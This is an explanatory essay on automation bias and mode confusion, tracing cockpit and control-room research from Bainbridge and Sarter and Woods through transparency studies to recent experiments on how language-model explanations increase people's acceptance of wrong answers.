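# Automation bias and mode confusion when the automation explains itself in fluent language

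## What did people learn about automation errors from machines that said little?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, which leads them to adopt its errors. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which state an automated system is in, and therefore about what it will do next. Both terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most of the research concerned airliners, but some cases came from chemical plants, power stations and operating theatres. The research grew faster in the 1980s, when airlines adopted "glass cockpit" aircraft, which had computer screens in place of many of the old dials and software that could fly most of the route.

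The machines in that research showed their state through lights, screens, chimes and a few stock phrases. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead gives a reason for each step in fluent prose and defends that reason when the user objects. The reasons can be false. Whether the old errors carry over to such a system depends on what those errors were, how good the evidence for them is, and how far the machines' limited output caused them.

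### The terms, with cockpit examples

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for some time. A pilot who stops comparing the fuel computer's figures with the gauges because the two have matched on every flight this year is complacent even if the two match again today, because the term describes how often a person checks, regardless of the outcome.

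Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and they divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, the crew misses a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, the aircraft drifts off its assigned altitude, no alert sounds, and nobody looks at the altimeter. In a commission error, the crew acts on wrong automated advice, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because a message reports a fire that the engine's own gauges don't show. A pilot can make a commission error by not looking at the gauges, by looking and discounting them, or by looking and taking nothing in. Writers on artificial intelligence tend to use a broader word, overreliance, for any acceptance of a system's wrong output.

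A mode is a system state that determines how the system responds to a given input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. Someone starts a film with the remote set to "VCR", then the telephone rings and the mute button does nothing, because mute works only in the "TV" setting. In one airliner of the early 1990s, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same small window, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do next. An automation surprise is an action by the automation that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

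### Watching a machine that has been right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an early and still widely read account from the process industries, explains why people monitor automation badly. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the remaining tasks, including monitoring the automation. Vigilance experiments had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much either, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

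Bainbridge also questioned whether operators are competent to supervise automation. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, using more variables and working faster, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a more general level whether the results look acceptable. Meanwhile, the skills needed to take over fade from lack of use. The first operators of an automated plant rely on expertise from their manual days that their successors will never acquire. Faults can also stay hidden, because an automatic controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously."

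Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. Later writers used the term "verification cost" for the effort it takes to check an output with the information at hand.

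These arguments were well informed but had few measurements behind them. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant proportion of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting its failures than those whose routine kept changing.

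Constant reliability, then, made participants worse at noticing failures, whether the routine was consistently good or consistently mediocre. When they had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the busy participants could see the failures, but they had shifted their attention to other work and away from a routine that seemed to need little of it. That is less damning than the word "complacency" suggests, and a manager might call it sensible. Whether they checked too little depends on how often the routine failed and how serious a miss would be, and a desktop simulation leaves out the consequences. Participants also had only two hours to get used to the machine, while an airline pilot has years.

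### Following a cue that is wrong

Complacency alone would not explain why people act on false advice when they have good evidence in front of them. The main source on this behaviour is a series of simulator studies that Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois in Chicago, ran with Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described one study in which eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The volunteers who had only the flight instruments responded at a much higher rate than those who also had the aid.

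*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how people performed on the same events in the same tasks, with and without a computer aid. This tested whether the aid caused the errors or whether people simply miss things in any long, dull task. At least the omission errors came from having the aid, since people without it faced the same events and had no such lapse. On the events where the aid made no error, people who had it did modestly better than those who did not, a result that later retellings often drop.

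The two results together make it possible to estimate whether an aid improves performance overall. Suppose that an aid adds 2 percentage points to performance on the events it handles correctly and subtracts 40 on the events it gets wrong. These figures are invented, but a loss much larger than the gain is realistic. The aid then improves overall performance only if it errs on fewer than about one event in twenty. Better aids err less often, but if people check them less, as one would expect, each error does more harm. The net effect therefore can't be calculated from the aid's accuracy alone.

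Results from students in a basic simulator may not apply to airline crews, so Mosier and colleagues tested professional glass-cockpit pilots on flights where they could make both kinds of error. Later experiments in the same programme found the bias in crews as well as in people who flew alone.

### Losing track of the mode

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, at Ohio State University, studied a different failure, in which the automation works exactly as designed but the pilots do not know what it is designed to do. They studied the flight management system, the computers that follow a route and altitude profile entered by the crew. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, collects the work. Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of those, 45 percent agreed that the system still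 had modes and features they did not understand. That percentage is uncertain because only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and puzzled pilots may well have been more inclined to answer, so the incidents they described are more useful.

In one of these, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did, but left 31,000 feet in the computer as the cruise altitude. When the aircraft later reached the point on the display where the descent should have begun, it stayed level, although every automatic system was engaged. While the pilots worked out why, the airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once they got the descent going, the computer set a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the speed up to its limit. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command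 from the crew. Most often, the system dropped a rate of climb or descent that the pilot had selected and switched to another mode, because the selected rate was taking the airspeed out of its permitted range.

Sarter and Woods then built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around such situations. Twenty airline pilots flew it, 14 with line experience on the aircraft and 6 at the end of their training for it. Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with any of the standard tasks, such as changing a route or setting up a holding pattern.

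The pilots had trouble with rare events, most clearly when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. During the takeoff roll, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward and controls them until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then and lets go, they advance again, so the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. One of the four who would disconnect it at once said he thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. When asked how to leave the automatic approach mode, as they would have to if another aircraft were in the way, only three pilots could name all three methods, and seven could name none.

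Late in the flight, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indications vanished from the main attitude display. Some pilots took minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly. Afterwards, several pilots were surprised by their own performance. One remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Ordinary flying had seldom tested those parts of their knowledge, so they had not noticed the gaps.

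The study had a small sample of twenty paid volunteers in a training device, and some of the probes asked pilots what they would do instead of having them do it. In the debriefing, a few participants insisted that in a real aborted takeoff they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that someone who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to stop them. That seems right, although the study's evidence is not enough to settle it.

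Their explanation of why such errors multiply is the part of their work most relevant to newer machines. Psychologists first described mode errors in devices like word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. There, a user makes a mode error by typing a command suited to one mode while the program is in another, and the odd result usually appears at once. A flight management system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, when the system's protective limits take effect, or as a side effect of an input the pilot made for another purpose. A crew can therefore end up in the wrong mode without having done anything wrong, and its error is then a failure to intervene. The consequences may not appear for many minutes. To keep up, a pilot must know the conditions for every such change and look at the right indicator at the right moment, and the changes are most frequent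 in the busiest parts of a flight.

An airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after a pilot apparently changed the automation's mode by accident while selecting a lower altitude. In this mode, OPEN DESCENT, the engines went to idle and the automation kept the chosen speed by adjusting the pitch of the nose, regardless of any altitude limits the crew had programmed. Two of the three ways to enter the mode involved pulling a knob. The third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The crew discovered the situation 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

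Better training cannot prevent some automation errors. Degani once set his car's cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow, rainy traffic, then pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot to coast, but when the car slowed to 40 the cruise control took hold and drove it into an intersection. Andre and Degani show that the switches look the same whether cruise control is merely on or is waiting to resume a stored speed. Because the dashboard did not show the difference, even a driver who understood the system perfectly but had forgotten what he last pressed could not tell whether the car would keep coasting or resume the stored speed when he lifted his foot.

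### San Francisco, 2013

In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) quotes the official report on the sequence of events.

The aircraft needed to descend faster to reach its proper approach path. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, "flight level change speed", to steepen the descent. That mode takes an aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has selected, and the selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which also changed the autothrottle to its HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. He then pitched the nose down to descend faster. Neither he, the pilot monitoring, nor the observer on the flight deck noted the mode change. The aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew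 tried to break off the landing at 100 feet, but it was too late, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the wall.

This sequence did not require a malfunction. As at Bangalore, the mode changed because of an action the pilot took for another reason. The mode's name cannot have helped, since a tired person might easily read "hold" to mean that the system would hold the speed. On the 737 that Sarter and Woods studied, a similar indication during takeoff meant that the autothrottle had stopped moving the levers. The instruments showed the airspeed, yet three people let it decay. This fits the pattern of an omission error, in which people rely on a normally dependable system's lack of intervention instead of checking the evidence. The official report listed expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation among the causes, but nobody can tell from one accident how much each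 contributed.

Sheridan, an engineer who had worked on the problem since the 1970s, saw two possible lessons. One is that pilots need more training in the logic of autothrottle modes and need to follow procedures more closely. The other is that beyond a certain level of complexity, an operator under pressure may not be able to use a system confidently, however good the training. The cruise control case gives some reason to take the second lesson seriously.

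### "Strong, silent and difficult to direct"

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew these studies together. Pilots and instructors had described to them automation that was strong but at times silent. It could move the controls, sometimes against the pilot's inputs, and was hard to redirect when time was short. In their analysis, surprises were most likely when a system acted without an immediately preceding instruction, when the crew's understanding of it had gaps, and when it gave weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. They also found that crews seldom discovered a misunderstanding from the displays and usually noticed it only when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, by which time there might be little time left.

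The word "silent" can mislead, because these cockpits had plenty of indicators. A panel on the attitude display named the active modes, and spoken warnings told crews to pull up from approaching ground. The computers also displayed text messages. Of the incidents that the 737 pilots reported, 54 concerned data entries that the computer rejected, often because the fleet was flying with three slightly different versions of the software. Pilots complained that the message "Invalid Entry" didn't help them find the right format. The automation didn't give reasons for its actions or notice of what it would do next, and pilots had no way to ask. These gaps show in the questions that Woods and Sarter collected from pilots, such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" The human-factors term for the remedy is transparency, meaning information that a system gives about its state, reasons,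 limits or next steps. Donald Norman, a psychologist who had written on mode errors, proposed in 1990 that automation should keep up something like the running conversation of a human crew.

Woods and a co-author returned to the description in 2024, adding "wrong" to it, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. The MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS worked as designed and pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not pitching up too steeply. It could overpower the pilots, and it started again five seconds after each activation ended. Before the first crash, the manuals did not mention MCAS by name. After that crash, Boeing's procedure told crews to turn a trim wheel by hand, but air loads at high speed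 made this ineffective, and switching the electric trim back on also reactivated MCAS.

In this last case, an explanation from the software would have helped the MAX crews only partly. It would have named the system that was moving their aircraft, which would have been very valuable. But the software had false information about the aircraft, so its explanation would also have wrongly stated, in clear words, that the nose was too high.

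### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training on examples and ratings of good answers, it can follow instructions and hold a conversation, and its replies are as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right. An agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal. It can edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages, look at the results and go on to the next step, sometimes for hours. On a nine-level scale of automation that Sheridan reprints, a chatbot that recommends one course of action is at the fourth level, and an agent that acts and then informs its user is at the seventh. Agents also have modes, for example one in which they may only propose changes and another in which they may make them. The user of an agent can type the question that a pilot could only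 mutter at a panel of lights, "Why did it do this?", and will get a reply.

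## Did researchers expect talking automation to solve the problem?

Some researchers had asked for something close to a machine that can answer questions about its own actions. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, presented at a Royal Society meeting on human factors in high-risk work, Norman (1989) argued that automation did its job well in normal conditions but that its designers had left out the feedback people need when conditions stop being normal, whereas critics at the time blamed accidents on too much automation. He wrote that the automation had an "intermediate level of intelligence", enough to take over the flying but not enough to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more so.

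### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman based his argument on cases such as a 1985 China Airlines flight, in which an outer engine on a 747 slowly lost power. This would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it until it could correct no further. The crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it was badly damaged.

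The second case came from a 1987 report to NASA's voluntary reporting system. Soon after a three-engined airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer told the captain that the fuel level in tank number 3 was dropping even though all three engines were drawing from tank number 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, the load was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating without any sign except the slow turning of the wheel.

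All three men had that sign in front of them. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the leak in a NASA flight simulator, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, although he had read the incident report. So the crews technically had the information, but nobody had drawn their attention to it.

Norman then proposed two thought experiments. In the first, a captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the second, to the first officer, who flies by hand. In both, the one flying compensates for any fault that develops. With the autopilot, the crew will notice the fault only by chance. The first officer, Norman supposed, would at some point remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more---I wonder what's happening?" The captain would look into it, and the crew would almost certainly find the fault much earlier. Since the captain has given up the controls in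 both cases, giving them up cannot be the cause of the trouble. The crew finds the fault earlier in the second case because the first officer mentions the corrections.

Norman had no data for this comparison when he wrote, but he was planning a formal experiment. The fuel leak partly supports him, because the second officer's remark did start the search. But the first officer in the thought experiment has the advantage over the autopilot both of talking and of having his hands on the wheel, where he feels that he is pushing harder than he was ten minutes ago. Norman credits the talk with what both advantages achieve together, though a machine that talked well but did not track its own corrections would have nothing useful to report.

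### What the argument assumes about the speaker

The first officer reports what he has observed and admits that he cannot explain it. He has recommended nothing, so he has no conclusion to defend. The captain knows from the remark where to look, and can check it against the wheel and the gauges within seconds. The second officer in the real incident spoke the same way because he did not know why the tank was emptying.

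Suppose instead that the first officer had said, "I'm holding a little right wheel, which is normal at this weight." He would have talked just as much, but the captain would have been worse off than with a silent autopilot, because the explanation would have given him a reason not to look. Norman worried that talkative machines would nag, but he did not discuss this kind of reassurance.

His third case involved a silent human pilot. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The first officer had said that they were too low, and the captain had not replied. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, rarely replied and often flew low, but this time he was incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack. United Airlines had earlier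 asked captains to feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

Norman took the Cape Cod crash as evidence that poor communication causes the harm, with or without automation. The crash is also evidence that talk by itself is a weak safeguard. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts, and his instruments showed a steep, fast descent, but he did not take over from the captain, who was his employer. He could learn nothing from the captain's silence because the captain was always silent. A listener would have the same problem with a partner who sounded equally confident on good days and bad ones, because a report helps only if it would have been different had things been going wrong.

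Norman admitted that engineers were far from being able to build what he wanted. Any competent programmer could write a check for growing rudder correction or for fuel leaving the wrong tank, he wrote, but the next fault would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly. Nobody knew how to solve the general case, which would need a machine that monitored its own monitoring, or how to present such information without irritating people. He argued that designers so often left feedback out because the automation itself works without it.

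### Cars that announce their braking

Norman later wrote on his website that the essay was still relevant as automation moved into cars. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) cited it and reported one of the few experiments of the period in which the automation spoke. Sixty-four students at Stanford drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. When a hazard appeared, such as debris or a jaywalker, the car braked by itself. One group heard nothing. The second heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. The third heard the reason, "Obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard both, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The voice came about a second before the braking.

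Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who also heard the reason did so 1.06 times, the fewest of the four groups. Among drivers who were not told that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully even though the car never steered. If so, an accurate announcement caused a small case of mode confusion, but the experiment did not measure what drivers believed.

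The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of safe driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed between groups. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5 percent test about a quarter of the time. The road-edge result was stronger than that test requires, at roughly 1 in 100, so it is suggestive. The researchers also concluded that drivers disliked the combined message, but that message has the highest average score in their paper, on a scale where they say higher means more positive.

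Each alert accompanied a real hazard, so the drivers never had to decide whether to believe the voice. In a study that measured trust directly, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, found that explanations raised trust in a self-driving car if they came before it acted but did little if they came afterwards. Both studies treat acceptance of the car as good, which it is if the car is right.

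### The Army's three levels

The best-known attempt to specify what a machine should tell its operator came from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a standard account of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. In that account people perceive the elements of a situation, comprehend what they mean together, and project what will happen next. The model asks an agent, which here means a robot or a planning program, to support each of these:

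- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcome it predicts, its chance of success or failure, and its uncertainty.

An operator does not always need all three levels. The proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough for someone in a hurry. Norman's first officer gives level 1 information and admits that he has none for level 2.

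Chen and colleagues also explained how to judge whether transparency works, using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Accepting correct advice is a hit, accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, rejecting correct advice is a miss, and rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. Good information should increase both hits and correct rejections, which improves the operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong. Information that only makes people say yes more often raises both hits and false alarms, which is a change in acceptance bias. Chen and colleagues therefore did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a person who learns more about an unreliable system should trust it less.

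*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by Chen and colleagues, describes trials of the model. In one, participants played the operator of several unmanned vehicles, and a planning program recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, the original report, describes three blocks of eight missions, with each participant working at all three levels of transparency. Participants were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones at the highest level, which gave them all three kinds of information. They took no longer and reported no more workload. When a second team repeated the experiment with a changed display, performance again peaked at the highest level, but participants took significantly longer, presumably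 because they were reading.

One trial used a program called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles while the participant had several other tasks to do. Some participants received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third received the reason and the age of the report behind it, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but not about the proposed one. Receiving the reason alone reduced complacent behaviour and improved their choices without adding to their workload. Participants who also received the report's age did about as badly as those who received no reason.

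An hour-old fog report is ambiguous, because the fog may have lifted. Participants apparently did not treat the ambiguity as a warning. In the two conditions where they made the worst choices, they also reported more trust in RoboLeader than participants in the middle condition did. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons brought no general benefit there, and they seemed to harm people whose questionnaire answers showed a tendency to complacency. So a short reason helped when it supplied a fact the operator lacked.

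Outside reviewers were less impressed by the model than its developers were. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the published trials by outcome and found the strongest support for better task performance and better-placed trust, although even these results did not always follow the predicted order of levels. Workload seldom changed in the predicted way. Few trials measured situation awareness, and where it improved the effects were small. In a trial with a robotic pack mule for infantry, the type of display explained about 6 percent of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons. Designers also put different content under the same level in different trials. Skraaning and colleagues called it premature to accept the model as validated.

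Later work gave the general idea somewhat more support. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that tested a transparency model for autonomous collision avoidance, found effects on situation awareness and performance but none on mental workload. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of detail brought no further benefit.

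### Reactor crews

Most of these trials used students or simplified tasks. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. In the first two experiments, crews performed better when they could see information about the automation that works on single components, such as controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and protection systems. In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures and dedicated displays represented it to the crew as an agent, but the benefits did not reappear.

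The third experiment differed from the first two in more than the type of automation, so its failure to replicate their result does not show the cause. One plausible reason is that the state of a component is easy to check, since a valve is open or shut and the flow through it agrees or doesn't. An agent carrying out a procedure makes a chain of choices, so a crew supervising it has to follow the procedure as well as the display. Bainbridge made a similar point about asking people to check decisions they no longer make. Skraaning and Jamieson advised designers not to assume that transparency carries over from components to agents, and language models have since made such agents common.

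There is also a case for automation that doesn't explain itself. Skraaning and colleagues point to electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding and saves thousands of lives a year without explaining anything. A display that reported every intervention would distract the driver at a bad moment. They expect that showing operators everything would almost certainly overload them. But Boeing also chose silence for the software on the 737 MAX, because it mistakenly assumed that the function was fail-safe. Silence suits functions that the operator will never need to correct, but designers can be wrong about which functions those are.

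Little of this research dealt with speech. The Army trials mostly used icons, maps, charts and short text. Decades after Norman published his thought experiment, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues noted in *Can we talk?* that researchers knew little about the effect of automation that communicates by sound. They proposed that spoken conversation would be the best way to keep the operators of unmanned aircraft informed.

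### Reasons that raise trust too far

Two sets of experiments gave early reason to doubt that explanations would make people more careful. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They began by assuming the aid was reliable, but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it deserved their reliance. Telling them why the aid might err increased their trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

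This result does not depend on the explanation being false. Knowing the reason for an error seems to partly excuse it, because a mistake that a person can understand looks like an exception, while an unexplained one looks like a sign of general incompetence. The explanation corrected the students' tendency to reject good advice but made them more likely to follow bad advice. In principle, they could have used it to spot the slides on which the aid would fail. The students who trusted a poor aid more had instead drawn the broader and more comfortable conclusion that it could generally be trusted.

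Twenty years later, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested several forms of explanation based on principles from cognitive psychology in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023). Participants played a version of the game Coloured Trails and did a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce the errors that come from relying too much on the aid, and sometimes increased them. But participants who received explanations were faster and often more accurate overall, and did not find the tasks more or less demanding.

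An invented example shows how these results are compatible. An aid gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90. Without explanations, people accept 80 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 78 cases (72 where they accept right advice and 6 where they reject wrong advice). With explanations, they accept 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 85 cases (81 plus 4). Accuracy rises by seven points, but people also follow six wrong recommendations instead of four. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong and just accept more of both. Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how much harm the two extra errors do, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

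Some explanations reduce automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues, who deliberately made an image-reading program give wrong answers on some cases. Radiologists who saw the program's answer first followed it in 65 of 180 such cases. When the program also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that had most influenced its answer, they followed it in 32 of 180. The heatmap directed the radiologists back to the image but left them to judge what the marked area showed, whereas a written reason would also have supplied an interpretation.

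## Do fluent explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers?

With older aids, a heatmap helped radiologists resist wrong answers, but written explanations in other experiments made people no less willing to follow bad advice, and sometimes more willing. A language model attaches a written explanation to nearly every answer, right or wrong, and several research groups have now measured how those explanations affect readers. An explanation can change two different things about a reader's decisions, and some of the disagreement between the studies comes from conflating the two.

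### Telling right from wrong, and saying yes

An explanation can change a reader's sensitivity or acceptance bias, the two measures that Chen and colleagues used to judge the Army's displays. Each has a standard formula. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

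- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- acceptance bias = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is 0 when people accept right and wrong answers equally often, however many they accept. Bias is positive when people lean towards accepting answers. Textbooks usually give it the opposite sign. With the invented aid described earlier, explanations raised H from 80 to 90 percent and F from 40 to 60 percent. Sensitivity fell only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.03, while bias rose from 0.29 to 0.77.

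Before chatbots became common, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The study compared recommendations with and without explanations on several tasks, one of which used questions from the American law-school admission test. The explanations for those questions came from a commercial preparation guide, and the researchers cut them to two sentences per question. A language model can produce an explanation of that kind for any answer.

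### Questions the reader cannot answer alone

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with an observation of 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks. In 9 of those 13, the participant submitted the wrong answer, with an average confidence of about 6 out of 7.

They followed this with a controlled experiment on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions about little-known facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Some of its replies gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT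 why a given answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong.

When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and of wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent.

People in this experiment accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer usually looked more plausible. Sensitivity was therefore negative, at −0.33 for bare answers and −0.17 with explanations, while bias toward accepting answers rose from 0.61 to 0.86. By this measure, the explanations helped people slightly to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they mainly made people more likely to accept an answer. Averaged over Theta's right and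 wrong answers, the share of correct final answers rose from 44.5 to 47.7 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted to know whether the kind of explanation matters. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument, and gave them problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges, which few of them could solve. Each participant saw eight problems with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Correct judgments earned 25 cents each. There were five groups of 25 people:

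- The first saw only the answer.
- The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering.
- The third saw a summary of the trace, which is what most commercial chatbots show.
- The fourth saw a post-hoc explanation, here an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards.
- The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were right, these two figures determine the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The formulas above then give sensitivity and bias.

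| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

For the one-sided argument, for example, 75 percent corresponds to a point 0.67 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve, and 58 percent to a point about 0.21 above it. The difference is 0.46, and half the sum is 0.44.

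Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity). Their figures support this less than the wording suggests. Sensitivity was about the same for people who read the trace as for people who read both sides, and it was higher with every kind of explanation than with the bare answer. The two-sided version did differ in raising sensitivity without changing bias, while the trace and the one-sided argument raised both.

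Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, this share is highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent with the one-sided argument, 41.9 percent with the trace and 40.9 percent with arguments on both sides. They acknowledge the high figure for the no-explanation group in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. That may be so, but the comparison still contradicts their claim.

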